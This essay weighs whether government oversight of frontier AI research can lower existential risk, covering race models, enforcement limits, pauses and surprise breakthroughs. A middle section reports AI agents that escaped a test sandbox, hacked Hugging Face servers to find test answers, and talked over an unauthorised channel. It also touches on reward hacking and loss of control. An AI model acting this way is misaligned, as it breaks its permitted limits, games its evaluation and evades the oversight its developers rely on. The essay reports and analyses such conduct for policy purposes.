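# Can regulating AI research reduce existential risk? The evidence, and the limits set by circumvention and unforeseen breakthroughs

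## What oversight of AI research is and what it is meant to prevent

Oversight of AI research is any government-backed outside check on capability research, which aims to make AI models more capable rather than to make them safe or serve customers. It ranges from a duty to publish test results to a ban. People who call for it are mostly concerned about existential risk, the risk of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's prospects. They focus on frontier models, the most capable AI models at a given time, which a small number of companies build.

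Such oversight can fail even when a government is willing to impose it. Companies and states may circumvent a rule, which here means continuing a restricted activity beyond the rule's effect, whether lawfully or not. A breakthrough, meaning a discovery that raises what AI can do by much more than the recent trend predicted, may also leave regulators with rules that fit an older technology.

### Loss of control and misuse

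In a loss-of-control scenario, AI systems operate outside human control, and regaining control is extremely difficult or impossible. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an expert review of the evidence, lists three conditions for this. The systems must be capable enough to undermine human control, they must have a tendency to do so, and people must have deployed them where they have the access to do harm. The tendency could come from a person instructing a system to cause damage. The more common worry is misalignment, meaning behaviour that conflicts with what developers or users intend, because ordinary training can produce it by accident. In one experiment, researchers trained an AI agent to collect a coin that always lay in the same spot. When they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old spot, because it had learned a goal the researchers did not intend.

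Nobody knows how likely the extreme version is. According to the report, some experts find human extinction plausible, while others think AI will never have the necessary abilities or that monitoring will catch dangerous behaviour in time. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at the AI company Anthropic, put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade at more than 10%, according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race*, though this is only one informed person's judgement. In February 2026 the report assessed that current systems posed no immediate loss-of-control risk, partly because AI agents could not yet sustain long operations on their own. An incident in July, described below, has weakened that reason.

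Misuse is when a person deliberately uses a capable model to do harm. The report classifies cyberattacks and biological and chemical threats as misuse, according to a summary by IISD, a sustainable-development institute. The existential threat from misuse is usually a biological weapon that its makers could not have built without the model's help.

Misuse and loss of control call for somewhat different checks. An outsider who wants to misuse a model must first get access to it, so a check before release can stop a good deal of misuse, theft and rogue employees aside. Loss of control can begin as soon as a sufficiently capable model is running anywhere, including on its developer's own machines before release.

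### How a company makes a frontier model

Workers first collect and clean the data. In pretraining, the developer then feeds the model billions or trillions of examples, and an algorithm adjusts the strengths of the connections in its network, called "weights", whenever its predictions are wrong. This takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. Developers track progress with the pretraining loss, which measures how badly the model predicts text it has not seen.

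Regulators can measure pretraining by the compute it uses. Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, and a compute threshold is the amount above which legal duties apply. Any fixed threshold becomes less useful as better methods raise algorithmic efficiency, which is how much capability a given amount of compute produces. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* adds that recent gains have come increasingly from later stages of training and from letting models compute for longer when they answer. A regulator who looked only at the size of pretraining runs would miss both sources of improvement.

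After pretraining, developers train the model further, a stage called post-training. They train it on examples from a particular field, or use reinforcement learning, which rewards good outputs and penalises bad ones. Post-training takes less compute and more labour than pretraining. It also includes distillation, in which one model is trained on the outputs of a stronger one. Some researchers have distilled highly capable models with as few as 1,000 examples. Distillation cannot advance the frontier by itself, since it needs a stronger model to copy, but it cheaply spreads abilities to developers who could never have afforded the original work. A regulator could inspect what developers reward, or set rules on who may train on a model's outputs.

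Developers alternate this training with tests until the model meets their specifications. Some tests measure dangerous abilities, such as hacking, and developers may turn off safeguards during these tests to find the limit of what the model can do. An outside body could run such tests itself or set conditions for the premises where they take place.

A company's own staff start using a new model, often well before any customer does. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025), a primer on this internal use, expects the most advanced future systems to run first inside the companies that build them, and warns that competition may lead companies to release less and keep more for themselves. Internal use matters most when the model is used for AI research. When AI does a growing share of the research that produces better AI, the process is called recursive self-improvement. A government could require a company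 to report that it is using a model for AI research, or to wait before it starts.

At the last stage, release, a company can keep the weights to itself and offer the model through an app or a paid connection, or it can publish an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run. A regulator can order a company to disable a model it hosts, but no order can recall copies of an open-weight model that people have already downloaded. In June 2026 the US government used export controls against two Anthropic models, and Anthropic had to disable them for everyone until the government lifted the restrictions two weeks later (Kahn and Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI’s rogue hacking incident was a warning shot*).

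### Use, release and research

A government that wants to regulate AI can therefore target how people use it, which models companies release, or the research that makes models more capable. Steven Koonin, a fellow at Stanford's Hoover Institution, thinks much of the public debate confuses these targets. *Regulating AI Development* (Koonin, 2026) distinguishes the use of AI, in hiring, lending, medical diagnosis or policing, from the development of ever more capable systems. Koonin argues that regulating use is feasible and already under way, but that development is harder to regulate because inspectors cannot easily tell a data centre that trains a frontier model from one that forecasts the weather, and because no single country can decide what the rest of the world builds. Koonin accepts that domestic oversight can make companies within a jurisdiction more open and accountable.

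Koonin treats release and research together as development, but rules on release apply to products on their way to market, and the work inside a company before that falls under rules on research. Most existing law covers release. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026) traces this to assumptions that lawmakers took from older product regulation: that a company finishes developing a product before deploying it, that the danger comes from outside use, and that legal duties begin at market entry. None of these fits a model that a company's staff use every day while they are still changing it. The same paper points out that regulators can observe signals from outside release but almost none from internal use. Peter Wallich, who formerly worked at the UK government's AI Security Institute, told Kahn and Forlini that most regulation leaves out internal use and is "fundamentally limited"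 as a result.

### The instruments, from mildest to strictest

Governments have roughly six instruments, which they can combine.

1. **Disclosure.** The company must publish or report certain facts. California and New York already require frontier developers to publish a safety framework and an account of each model's abilities and risks, as Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* notes. The company's own proposal goes further: a risk report at least every six months and notice of serious security incidents within 15 days, in the summary by the technology news site The Decoder. The regulator still learns only what the company has noticed and written down.

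2. **Audit.** An independent evaluator checks the company's claims. Since a company that picks its own auditor may pick a lenient one, Anthropic proposes that evaluators have no financial ties to the developer and that a rating and assignment system govern who audits whom.

3. **Embedded evaluators.** These are outside assessors with access inside an AI company similar to an employee's. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, likens them to the supervisors whom bank regulators sometimes station inside banks. In the plan that Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, sets out, they would report incidents and examine the training process as well as the finished model.

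4. **A licence before release.** The company may not put a model on the market until a regulator approves it. Frontier models should pass rigorous tests as cars, aircraft and drugs do, Amodei argued in an essay that Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) covered, and the authorities should block or reverse the release of those that fail. Koonin expects little from safety tests as a condition of release, given how many risks there are, how flexibly people use the models and how fast the technology moves.

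5. **Pacing.** Here the government deliberately limits how fast capabilities grow, without stopping development. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* defines it by the time at which developers in a given jurisdiction reach AI above a specified level of capability. One concrete version, from Amodei, is a wait of 60 to 90 days before a company may use a new model to develop the next one. Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, co-founders of OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, propose limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*.

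6. **Prohibition.** The law bans some kind of research outright, for a period or for good. Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project comes close to this. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*”, calls for a pause in AI research and development as soon as possible, while the United States tries to negotiate a slowdown with China. Should China prove determined to race regardless, Lifland would resume, as slowly as the US lead allows.

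Stricter oversight does not necessarily cover more of a company's AI research. Requiring a licence before release burdens a company far more than a resident evaluator does, but the licensing office sees only the models that the company wants to sell. This began to matter in practice in the summer of 2026.

### The OpenAI and Hugging Face incident of July 2026

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could hack. It ran them with reduced safeguards to measure their full ability, in an environment that was supposed to keep them off the internet. The models were working as agents, meaning they had tools and a goal to pursue over many steps. They escaped the environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, looking for the answers to their test. They also compromised part of OpenAI's own research infrastructure. No person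 had told them to do any of this. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) calls the episode a "warning shot".

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, found that roughly 700 agents attacked Hugging Face over six days, according to Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026). It also found that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files through an unauthorised channel. The agents ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers. Hugging Face made the break-in public on 16 July, and OpenAI disclosed its part five days later.

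OpenAI (2026) stated in an update to its first disclosure that the model behind most of the intrusion was an internal research prototype it never meant to release. A licensing office would therefore have had no application to examine. OpenAI had held back the initial release of the other model involved, GPT-5.6 Sol, at the government's request, and made it widely available on 9 July only after talks about its safeguards. Within days, copies of it were taking part in the break-in. The talks may have made the public version safer, but OpenAI was running the test without the safeguards that protect its public products.

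OpenAI had earlier chances to intervene. In late May, one of its teams saw agents using the unauthorised channel and reaching the internet without permission. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alert, but the staff on call decided that the test could continue, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). OpenAI also found that its training may have encouraged the behaviour, since some agents had earned rewards after exploiting their surroundings in unintended ways. The problem therefore probably started in post-training, and someone inside the company could have seen the signs. An embedded evaluator might have acted on them, but might also have let the work continue, as OpenAI's own staff did.

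The incident is better evidence about where to put a check than about existential risk. Nobody was hurt, the economic damage was minimal, and the agents were pursuing a test score. Amodei fears that a later group of agents, equally misaligned but more capable, could cause catastrophic damage, though this is a forecast. Anthropic and Meta have since said that their models also hacked real systems during pre-release tests. OpenAI was running its test to decide what safeguards its models needed, so a law that restricted capability research but exempted safety work might not have covered the test.

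### The position in December 2026

The heads of leading laboratories now ask for limits that no federal law imposes. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), published on 30 November, outlines legislation that would include pacing but still rejects a full pause. Altman and Brockman published their own call the same day. In July, 1,171 employees of frontier companies had signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which asks the US government to support an international effort to build the tools for a deliberate slowdown. Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), an advocacy group, counts three states that have passed laws on frontier safety. At the federal level, the companies' commitments are voluntary, including the accord they signed at the White House in September, and binding bills are pending in Congress. *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) reports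 that David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's science and technology council, dismisses Amodei's plan as "regulatory capture", meaning rules that large companies can afford but start-ups cannot. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said "We can't pause" in September, citing China.

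## Arguments and models: when oversight lowers the risk and when it backfires

People who want governments to oversee capability research usually argue that safety work takes time, that competition pushes companies to cut it short, and that a company that does so bears only part of the resulting loss. Many critics accept much of this but doubt that a government can slow everyone who matters, and some expect a rule that slows only those who obey it to be more dangerous than no rule.

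### Why companies may not take the time

Joe Carlsmith argues in the essay series *How do we solve the alignment problem?* that developers have to learn how to make each generation of AI systems safe before they build it, and that running out of time at some stage could destroy humanity if the systems are powerful enough. Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic but writes in a personal capacity, wants AI to do much of the safety research because human researchers are scarce and slow, though it would still matter how much time the AI has. A critic of slowing down can deny that any realistic course of AI development ends in catastrophe. Carlsmith thinks a critic who accepts that some do has no plan for surviving those cases.

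Extra time helps only if researchers can do useful work with it. For this reason, Amodei thinks the 2023 calls for a pause made little sense. The models of that time could not act coherently as agents or deceive anyone to a significant degree, and studying their alignment was like studying human psychology through experiments on bacteria. Today's models misbehave in ways that researchers can learn from. Amodei now believes that an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk, if developers spend it on alignment. His judgement depends on how fast safety research would progress in that time, which nobody has measured.

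A company also has weaker reasons to wait than the rest of the world does. Suppose a company worth $1 trillion could lower the chance of human extinction by one percentage point by delaying a model for six months, which would cost it $20 billion. As investors, its shareholders can lose at most the value of the company, so the lower risk is worth no more than 1% of $1 trillion, or $10 billion, to them, which is less than the delay would cost. For the world's eight billion people, the same reduction would save 80 million lives in expectation. The shareholders would die too, which gives them a personal reason for care, but they are a tiny fraction of the people at risk.

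Normally lawsuits make companies take account of the harm they do to others. But after a large enough catastrophe, the company could not pay, or nobody would be left to sue. In *Regulating Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2016), the lawyer Matthew Scherer concludes that if AI could escape all human control and threaten humanity, legal measures would have to come before the harm. Carlsmith would make it illegal for a company to proceed until a neutral third party certified that its system met clear safety standards. Nuclear power and commercial flight are already regulated roughly this way, though they put far fewer lives at risk.

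### A model of the race

Competition can lead a company to cut safety work even when its managers would prefer to do more. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a small mathematical model of this, in which several teams race to build the first powerful AI. Each has a capability c and chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI causes a disaster with probability 1 − s and otherwise works as intended.

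Suppose the leading team has c = 3.0, and its one rival has c = 2.6 and has chosen s = 0.2, for a score of 2.4. The leader wins only if its own score, 3.0 − s, is more than 2.4, so it must keep its safety level s below 0.6. If it chooses a level just below 0.6, it wins, and the chance of disaster is just over 40%.

Now suppose a regulator sets a minimum safety level of 0.9 for both teams, and both do the minimum. The leader scores 2.1 and the rival 1.7. The leader still wins because it keeps its lead when both teams are equally safe, and the chance of disaster falls to 10%. The leader would win even at full safety, with a score of 2.0. But if the rule binds only the leader, its 2.1 loses to the rival's 2.4. The rival then builds the AI at a safety level of 0.2, and the chance of disaster rises to 80%.

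The rule does not need perfect compliance, though. When the leader is at 0.9, the rival can overtake it only by going below 0.5. A rival that broke the rule and went down to 0.6 would still lose, and the risk would stay at 10%. In this model, the rule still works if a rival cheats by up to the size of the leader's lead, which is 0.4 here. The size of law-abiding developers' lead therefore matters when designing oversight.

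The example holds the rival's choice fixed, but in the full model each team responds to the other. How much they cut safety depends on what Armstrong and colleagues call enmity, e. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and another team's success at 1 − e. If e = 0, the team does not care who wins, and if e = 1, it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose both teams know each other's capability, and call the gap between them Δ. To overtake a leader at safety level s, the rival must lower its own safety to s − Δ, which is also its chance of success if it overtakes. If the rival stays behind, the leader's likely success is worth s(1 − e) to the rival. Overtaking is therefore not worthwhile when s − Δ ≤ s(1 − e), which simplifies to s ≤ Δ/e. The leader settles at Δ/e, or at full safety if Δ/e is more than 1. With the gap of 0.4, the chance of disaster is 60% at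 e = 1 and 20% at e = 0.5. The example above corresponds to e = 2/3, where the leader stops at 0.6 and the rival would go as low as 0.2.

The warning about one-sided rules is also weaker if the rival can respond to the rule. A rival that knows the leader cannot go below a safety level of 0.9 can win at just under 0.5, so it has no reason to go down to 0.2. The chance of disaster is then about 50% rather than 80%. This is still worse than the 40% without a rule when e = 2/3, but slightly better than the 60% without a rule when e = 1. One-sided rules therefore do not always backfire in this model. They do the most damage when the rival cuts safety further than it needs to, perhaps because it does not know how far ahead it is.

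Armstrong and colleagues also vary the number of teams and what the teams know. The table shows the results of their formulas for teams with random capabilities between 0 and 2.

| What each team knows | Two teams, e = 1 | Five teams, e = 1 | Two teams, e = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 60% | 0% |
| Only its own | 33% | 67% | 19% |
| Everyone's | 42% | 67% | 23% |

*Chance of disaster*

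More teams and more enmity between them generally raise the risk. The one exception is that extra teams can lower the risk when skill matters much more than risk-taking and each team knows only its own capability, because the winner is then less likely to be a weak team taking chances. The race is safest when the teams know nothing about anyone's capability, including their own. A team that knows a rival is close behind has a reason to cut back on safety, while a team without that information can only weigh the average case.

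This is a problem for disclosure rules, because if a law makes companies publish what their models can do, each learns how close the others are. Confidential reports to a regulator avoid this, but Armstrong and colleagues note that secrecy can make it harder to build the trust that an agreement needs. Frontier companies can also test each other's released models, so even with confidential reports they would still know something about each other's capabilities.

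The model's percentages are not forecasts. In the model, each unit of safety gained always means a unit of speed lost, but in practice some safety work also makes a product more reliable and easier to sell. The model has only one race and one winner, and it leaves out the agreement that supporters of a slowdown want, in which the teams decide that nobody should finish yet.

### Whether rivals would rather wait

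People often describe AI competition as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by racing no matter what the other does, though both would prefer that neither raced. Carlsmith thinks it may be closer to a stag hunt, in which each side prefers to cooperate as long as the other does too.

In Carlsmith's example, two countries could rush to build superintelligence, AI far more capable than any human. If your country builds it first, the chance of extinction is 50%. If the other country does, the chance is 60%, and if humanity survives, that country sets the world order. If the other country is certain to rush, you have a strong reason to rush as well. But if the risk falls to 10% when both go slowly, rushing while the other country waits raises the risk of extinction from 10% to 50%.

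Whether a government should wait depends on how much it prefers winning to a shared outcome. On a scale where extinction is worth 0 and a world order of its own making is worth 1, rushing alone is worth 0.5. Going slowly together is worth 0.9 times the value it places on a shared outcome, so waiting is better if that value is above about 0.56. A government that sees anything short of victory as little better than extinction will rush, and so will one that does not believe in the danger. Carlsmith accepts that some governments may be like this. But when two governments would both wait if they trusted each other, one that announces that its rival is bound to cheat gives the rival a reason to cheat.

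A stag hunt needs much less enforcement than a prisoner's dilemma, because countries already want to comply and inspectors mainly have to reassure them that others will too. Whether the United States and China are in a stag hunt or a prisoner's dilemma depends on what their leaders believe about the risk, and those beliefs can change.

### Review boards for research

Yampolskiy and Fox (2012) made an early proposal for overseeing research itself in *Safety Engineering for Artificial General Intelligence*. Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, is AI with the broad abilities of a human mind. They considered research towards it unethical unless careful safety design came first. They proposed review boards for AI research, similar to those universities already have for medical and social research on people. Experts would decide whether each research proposal concerned a system for a limited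 purpose or might lead to AGI.

The boards would have stepped in earlier than a licence required before release, when little would be lost by stopping, but they would have had to judge where a line of research was heading before anyone had done it. Two years earlier, the legal scholar John McGinnis had pointed out in *Accelerating AI* (2010) that scientists find it hard to predict which discoveries will advance AI, so even those who wanted to avoid dangerous work might not recognise it. Sorting projects into safe and dangerous would also be of little use now, because frontier companies set out to build general systems. Nearly all their main projects would count as dangerous, and the boards would still have to decide which of them were safe enough.

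Future of Privacy Forum's *Designing an Artificial Intelligence Research Review Committee* (2019) extended the idea with a design based on institutional biosafety committees. It added features of the committees for human subjects and laboratory animals, so that riskier projects would receive more scrutiny. This seems a better fit than the medical model alone, because a board that protects research subjects looks mainly at harm to participants, while a biosafety committee also has to consider what might escape from the laboratory.

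Both proposals depend on the researchers answering to an institution that can refuse permission, and a board cannot stop a group that never submits its project.

### Research beyond the reach of a rule

McGinnis made this objection to all regulation of AI research. Bill Joy, a former chief technologist of Sun Microsystems, had urged the world to give up technologies that could lead to AI beyond human control, and suggested that scientists take something like a Hippocratic oath. McGinnis replied that many scientists would refuse the oath, that governments would not let their scientists keep it, and that private industry would pay others to break it. He argued that if the United States gave up AI alone, hostile states would have more reason to develop it. He thought a treaty would help little, because people could do AI research in a garage, whereas a nuclear bomb needs a large and visible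 industry. He also doubted that a country could enforce a ban even on its own residents.

Scherer illustrates the same difficulty with scikit-learn, a free library of machine-learning software. On one day in April 2015, nine users made nineteen changes to it. Those who gave a location were in Switzerland, France, the United States and India. Someone could later build the library into a system that none of the nine users had heard of. A company that disliked its country's rules could also move its AI work abroad, since the work needed little physical infrastructure.

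Scherer nonetheless thought regulation could work, because large companies were coming to dominate the field. Google had paid $500 million for the AI company DeepMind in January 2014. Scherer wrote that if computing power turned out to be crucial, governments and large corporations might be the only ones able to build strong AI for many years. Events have favoured Scherer over McGinnis on this point, since training a frontier model now takes so many specialised chips that only a handful of well-known companies do it. Carlsmith adds that the supply of advanced chips depends on very few firms, such as the chipmaker TSMC and ASML, which makes equipment that chip factories need. A government that wants to know who might be training a frontier model can therefore start with a small number of companies.

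Size is a weaker protection against developers who are catching up to the frontier. Carlsmith cites a 2024 estimate that the compute needed for a given level of performance halves about every eight months. If the leading developers pause and an unlawful project continues with a tenth as much compute, it needs a tenfold gain in efficiency to catch up. That takes a little over three halvings, or just over two years. With a hundredth of the compute, it takes about four and a half years. A pause might slow these gains, because fewer people would be working on them and they would have less compute for experiments. AI that does AI research might speed them up. If the halving time fell to four months, both periods would be half as long.

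Carlsmith concludes that a large coalition of countries could probably hold back the most dangerous systems for a few years, especially if it tightened its limits on compute as algorithms improved. Pauses of several decades look much harder, because governments would have to stop algorithms from improving anywhere, and that would mean watching researchers so closely that the surveillance itself would be frightening.

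Regulation may also favor developers who evade it. Kaushal and Nolan (2015), in Brookings' *Understanding Artificial Intelligence*, argue that compliance would slow teams that obey the law and give evaders an advantage, which they call "a very bad trade to make" if the first AI to surpass humans ends up dominating. This is the one-sided rule from the race model, so evasion changes who finishes first only if it gains the evaders more ground than the law-abiding developers' lead. When Kaushal and Nolan wrote, they could reasonably imagine dozens of secret projects that needed little more than computers and engineers. Today a secret project would start far behind, unless it stole a frontier model or had a government's resources.

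A regulator can also reward compliance. Under Scherer's proposal, an agency would certify AI systems as safe. Makers and operators of certified systems would have limited liability for harm, while those of uncertified systems would have to pay for any harm their systems caused, even if they had not been careless. A company that skipped certification would move faster but take on a large financial risk. That risk should influence businesses with assets and customers, but it would do little about a foreign state, a criminal group, or a disaster too large for anyone to pay for.

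McGinnis, like Kaushal and Nolan, would rather have the government fund safe AI. Under McGinnis's plan, panels of scientists would choose projects that advanced AI with suitable safeguards, much as the US National Institutes of Health fund medical research. Scherer doubts that this would be enough, because private spending would far exceed that of any likely public programme and companies would still need a reason to use the results. McGinnis was also less worried about the danger. He argued that AI need not share the drive for power that evolution gave to animals, and that programmers could correct mere indifference to human welfare. The Hugging Face break-in, which OpenAI's own training may have encouraged, suggests that this indifference is harder to correct than McGinnis supposed.

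### Verification and national interest

Koonin doubts that any country could check whether another was keeping to limits on AI development. Nuclear weapons programmes need plants that appear in satellite images, and seismometers can detect their tests. A secret biological programme leaves fainter traces, such as orders for dangerous DNA sequences or a campaign to vaccinate the country's own population. Koonin thinks AI development leaves no comparable traces. Koonin also questions the analogy with bank supervision, which works because banks need charters, deposit insurance and access to the central bank. An AI company that found supervision intolerable could move abroad or publish its models.

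Koonin's example of undetectable work is training a model with 70 billion parameters (adjustable numbers) on rented computers, which is well short of the frontier. A frontier training run needs a data centre that is hard to hide, even if outsiders can't tell what its chips are doing. Moving abroad is also harder than Koonin implies if the company needs chips that the United States and its allies can withhold. But the objection holds for work on better algorithms, which takes far less compute than a full training run, and it is strongest between rival states. Carlsmith, who favours restraint, shares this worry. The United States might be satisfied that China was building no new data centres and still not know about a secret research programme.

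Even if countries could check on each other, they might not want to comply. Koonin compares AI with climate change, where governments have repeatedly signed agreements and then missed their targets or withdrawn. AI brings military power as well as wealth, so the temptation to cheat is greater. Democracies would comply openly, while authoritarian states would do so when it suited them. Koonin calls regulation that slows the West but not its competitors "strategic abdication".

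AI differs from climate change in how much a country gains from its own restraint. A country that cuts its emissions pays the whole cost and gets a small share of the benefit, whereas one that holds back from building an AI it cannot control avoids a disaster that would hit its own people along with everyone else. Koonin's concern about who leads the field makes most sense when the leader stays in control of the technology, because it matters much less which country built a system that nobody can control. Opinions differ on whether governments would see it this way. LessWrong's *Regulation and AI Risk*, a short survey of the older debate, cites a 2009 argument by Shulman and Armstrong that AGI would be so destabilising that governments might cooperate more than usual. It also cites Gubrud, who feared in 1997 that advanced technology would make countries more self-reliant and cooperation harder.

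Koonin accepts domestic oversight that would require US companies to keep detailed records of capabilities, safety tests and incidents, and would let a government body read them in confidence and require fixes. Koonin also supports narrow international agreements, for example on AI that designs biological weapons or attacks nuclear command systems. Carlsmith is likewise more hopeful about rules within a country, where a government can punish illegal research, than about rules between countries. They disagree mainly about how much domestic rules can achieve. Rules that bind only a few US companies could lower the risk a good deal if those companies are likely to produce the most dangerous systems in the next several years and their lead is large enough.

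### What delay would cost

Any slowdown also delays the good that AI could do. Koonin lists drug discovery, medical diagnosis, farming and education, and predicts that doctors, farmers and everyone else who benefits would eventually force governments to lift the limits. Advocates of slowing down also feel the harm of delay. Amodei, for example, lost his father to a disease that became curable only a few years later.

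If superintelligence could cure most diseases, delaying it might let a great many people die. Carlsmith discusses a 2026 analysis by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who considers only the interests of people alive today and concludes that they would generally want a delay of a few years at most. The starting level of risk makes little difference, because more waiting would help people now alive only while the risk was falling faster than they were dying of other causes. This would be true even if superintelligence had a 99% chance of killing everyone.

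Carlsmith's own figures are more favourable to delay. About 60 million of the world's eight billion people die each year, or 0.75%. Carlsmith also assumes a 0.1% chance each year of an existential catastrophe from something other than AI, such as nuclear war or an engineered pandemic. Even if safe superintelligence ended both dangers at once, delaying it by a year would be worthwhile if that lowered the risk from AI by between 0.1 and 1 percentage point. The lower figure applies to someone who cares mainly about humanity's long-term survival, and the higher one to someone who cares mainly about people alive now. Carlsmith thinks safety researchers could easily lower the risk by that much each year for a few years, though perhaps not for decades.

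This supports a limited delay and counts against some stricter proposals. If the risk from AI were already as low as 1%, further delay would soon do more harm than good. A regulator that demanded something like formal proof of safety could keep a ban in place long after that point. The calculation also assumes that everyone stops and restarts at the right moment and that nothing else goes wrong. Pacing sacrifices less than a ban in any case, since people could keep using existing models while developers spent longer on the next one.

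### Rules that aim at the wrong thing

Safety staff have limited time, and a badly written rule can use it up. *Ways I Expect AI Regulation To Increase Extinction Risk* illustrates this with a short story. An engineer on a company's safety team worries that a new model has dangerous abilities nobody has explored. The regulator has flagged the model for being worse than the last one at recognising people with facial tattoos or partly shaved heads, and her manager orders her to work only on that. Everyone involved knows that the regulator's rules date from before the discovery that made the model dangerous.

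In another story, officials reject a small group's request for computing power to run a harmless safety experiment but approve large requests from defence contractors. The contractors know how to fill in the forms, and the government sees them as national assets. The essay calls its stories archetypes rather than predictions, and because they are fiction, they are not evidence of how often such things happen. But it cites real parallels, including review boards for research on human subjects and US environmental law, whose exemptions speed up oil and gas projects but few similar renewable ones.

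Koonin similarly fears that record-keeping duties could become "compliance theater". Scherer would have the legislature set only the goals and leave the details to a specialist agency, which can employ experts and change rules faster. This would make outdated rules less likely, but large companies could still influence the agency. Scherer accepts that money buys influence over agencies, as it does over legislatures and courts. Some forms of oversight can also backfire worse than others. A fixed list of tests can direct a whole safety team to the wrong problem, while an embedded evaluator who follows the work can ask about a danger that no rule mentions.

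### Concentrated power

Strict control of AI can give too much power to whoever enforces it. Uranium in bulk has only two main uses, bombs and electricity, so inspectors can track the fuel without monitoring everyone who uses electricity. AI chips run all kinds of programs, so a government that wanted to stop every dangerous use would have to closely monitor what businesses and private individuals do with them. A leader could use the same controls to stay in power permanently, and a permanent dictatorship could itself be an existential catastrophe.

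Carlsmith gives concentrated power as a central reason restraint might do more harm than good, but thinks most domestic regulation carries fairly little of this risk. The US Federal Aviation Administration certifies aircraft without building any, and an AI regulator could likewise approve models without owning them. Several companies could still compete and keep their secrets from one another.

This separation is difficult between countries. An international body would have to examine the most advanced methods before it approved a new AI model, and the United States would assume that any Chinese member of staff might pass them on. To avoid such leaks, governments might merge their work into one project or let one country dominate and impose the rules on the rest. Either course concentrates power. In the race model, merging teams usually makes a disaster less likely, but the model leaves out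 what the winner might do after winning.

Regulation can also strengthen private companies. *Ways I Expect AI Regulation To Increase Extinction Risk* describes a hypothetical law that forbids models above a compute threshold without a licence. In that scenario, useful open-weight models disappear, customers have to buy from the largest companies, and those companies' profits double. Officials could reduce this danger by exempting small developers and setting thresholds high enough to cover only frontier models. Carlsmith suggests spreading oversight across several independent bodies, making them work in the open and giving their powers an expiry date. An unregulated race could also leave one company or government with overwhelming power, so particular rules have to be compared with what would happen without them.

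### Unused hardware and the end of a pause

A pause may also increase risk later by allowing a sudden jump in training compute when it ends, a problem that AI researchers call "overhang". Suppose a rule freezes the size of the largest training run for three years, while the compute that a developer can buy for the same money doubles each year. When the rule ends, developers can immediately train a model with eight times as much compute. Without the rule, they would have scaled up in steps, and safety researchers and the public could have learned from the models in between.

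The jump would be sudden but not early. In this example, developers reach the eightfold level after three years with or without the freeze, and without it they would have trained several dangerous models by then. Stored-up hardware can cancel some of the benefit of a pause, but it would leave the world worse off only if it made the later stage so abrupt that people coped much worse than they would have with gradual progress. There might also be less unused hardware than the example assumes, because companies that cannot use more chips for training have less reason to buy them.

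A pause could do more harm by letting competitors catch up. In the race model, the leader's safety level depends on its lead. When enmity is at its highest, a pause that shrinks the lead from 0.4 to 0.1 raises the chance of disaster afterward from 60% to 90%. The leader loses its lead if it pauses alone, but not if a limit binds all the teams equally. How much that loss matters depends on whether the leader learns enough about safety during the pause.

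Carlsmith therefore advises thinking of restraint as a continuing process, rather than one long pause followed by a race. Developers would have to meet a safety standard at each new level of capability, and regulators would keep deciding whether further delay was justified. An essay by felipecalerof, *How should you slow down AI progress if it becomes necessary?*, similarly proposes slowing developers down most in the critical range of capabilities, where efforts to reduce risk achieve the most, and changing the limits as evidence comes in. One of its tools is a tax on the use of models that have reached a certain capability. Delay before the critical range uses up political support while models are still too weak for researchers to learn much from them, and delay after it comes too late. Regulators therefore have to know roughly when that range will begin, and an unexpected discovery could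 bring it forward.

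## Arguments from timing: what an unforeseen breakthrough does to a regulatory plan

A plan to limit AI research at the right moment assumes four things about any important discovery: the regulator knows what to look for, people outside the laboratory can see it, the authorities can contain it, and they can respond before it spreads. Which of these assumptions fails depends on how an unforeseen discovery comes about.

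### A new method found by accident

McGinnis's worry that scientists cannot predict which discoveries will advance AI applies most directly to basic methods. Byrnes (2025), a safety researcher who studies brain-like AI, describes an extreme case in *Foom & Doom 1*. Byrnes thinks that large language models (LLMs), the kind of AI behind ChatGPT, will never become superintelligent, but that a different learning algorithm will. The human cortex consists of roughly the same circuit repeated about 100 million times, the instructions for the whole brain fit in a small genome, and this one design let people invent both farming and rockets. From this, Byrnes infers that there is a fairly simple and very powerful learning algorithm that nobody has worked out yet.

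Byrnes guesses that one gaming graphics card could train such an AI from scratch to human level. He also guesses that, once the method did anything impressive, reaching superintelligence would take another 0 to 30 person-years of work, which a team of 15 could do in two years at most. In *AI 2027*, a well-known scenario based on LLMs, getting from impressive results to superintelligence takes millions of person-years of research.

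All four assumptions fail here. Regulators would be watching data centres, while the important work would consist of small experiments and freely published papers. Researchers in this area often describe their work as making AI more controllable or robust, so officials might welcome it. After publication, tens of thousands of people around the world could train the AI. Byrnes also expects superintelligence to arrive while the developers are still testing, so a licence required before release would come too late, and a duty to report internal use might too.

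The compute figure is a guess based on Byrnes's views about the brain, and Byrnes does not defend it in the essay. Byrnes also expects LLMs to remain research aids comparable to a search engine. If LLMs instead find the next method themselves inside a large company, an embedded evaluator has some chance of noticing.

### An ability discovered in a finished model

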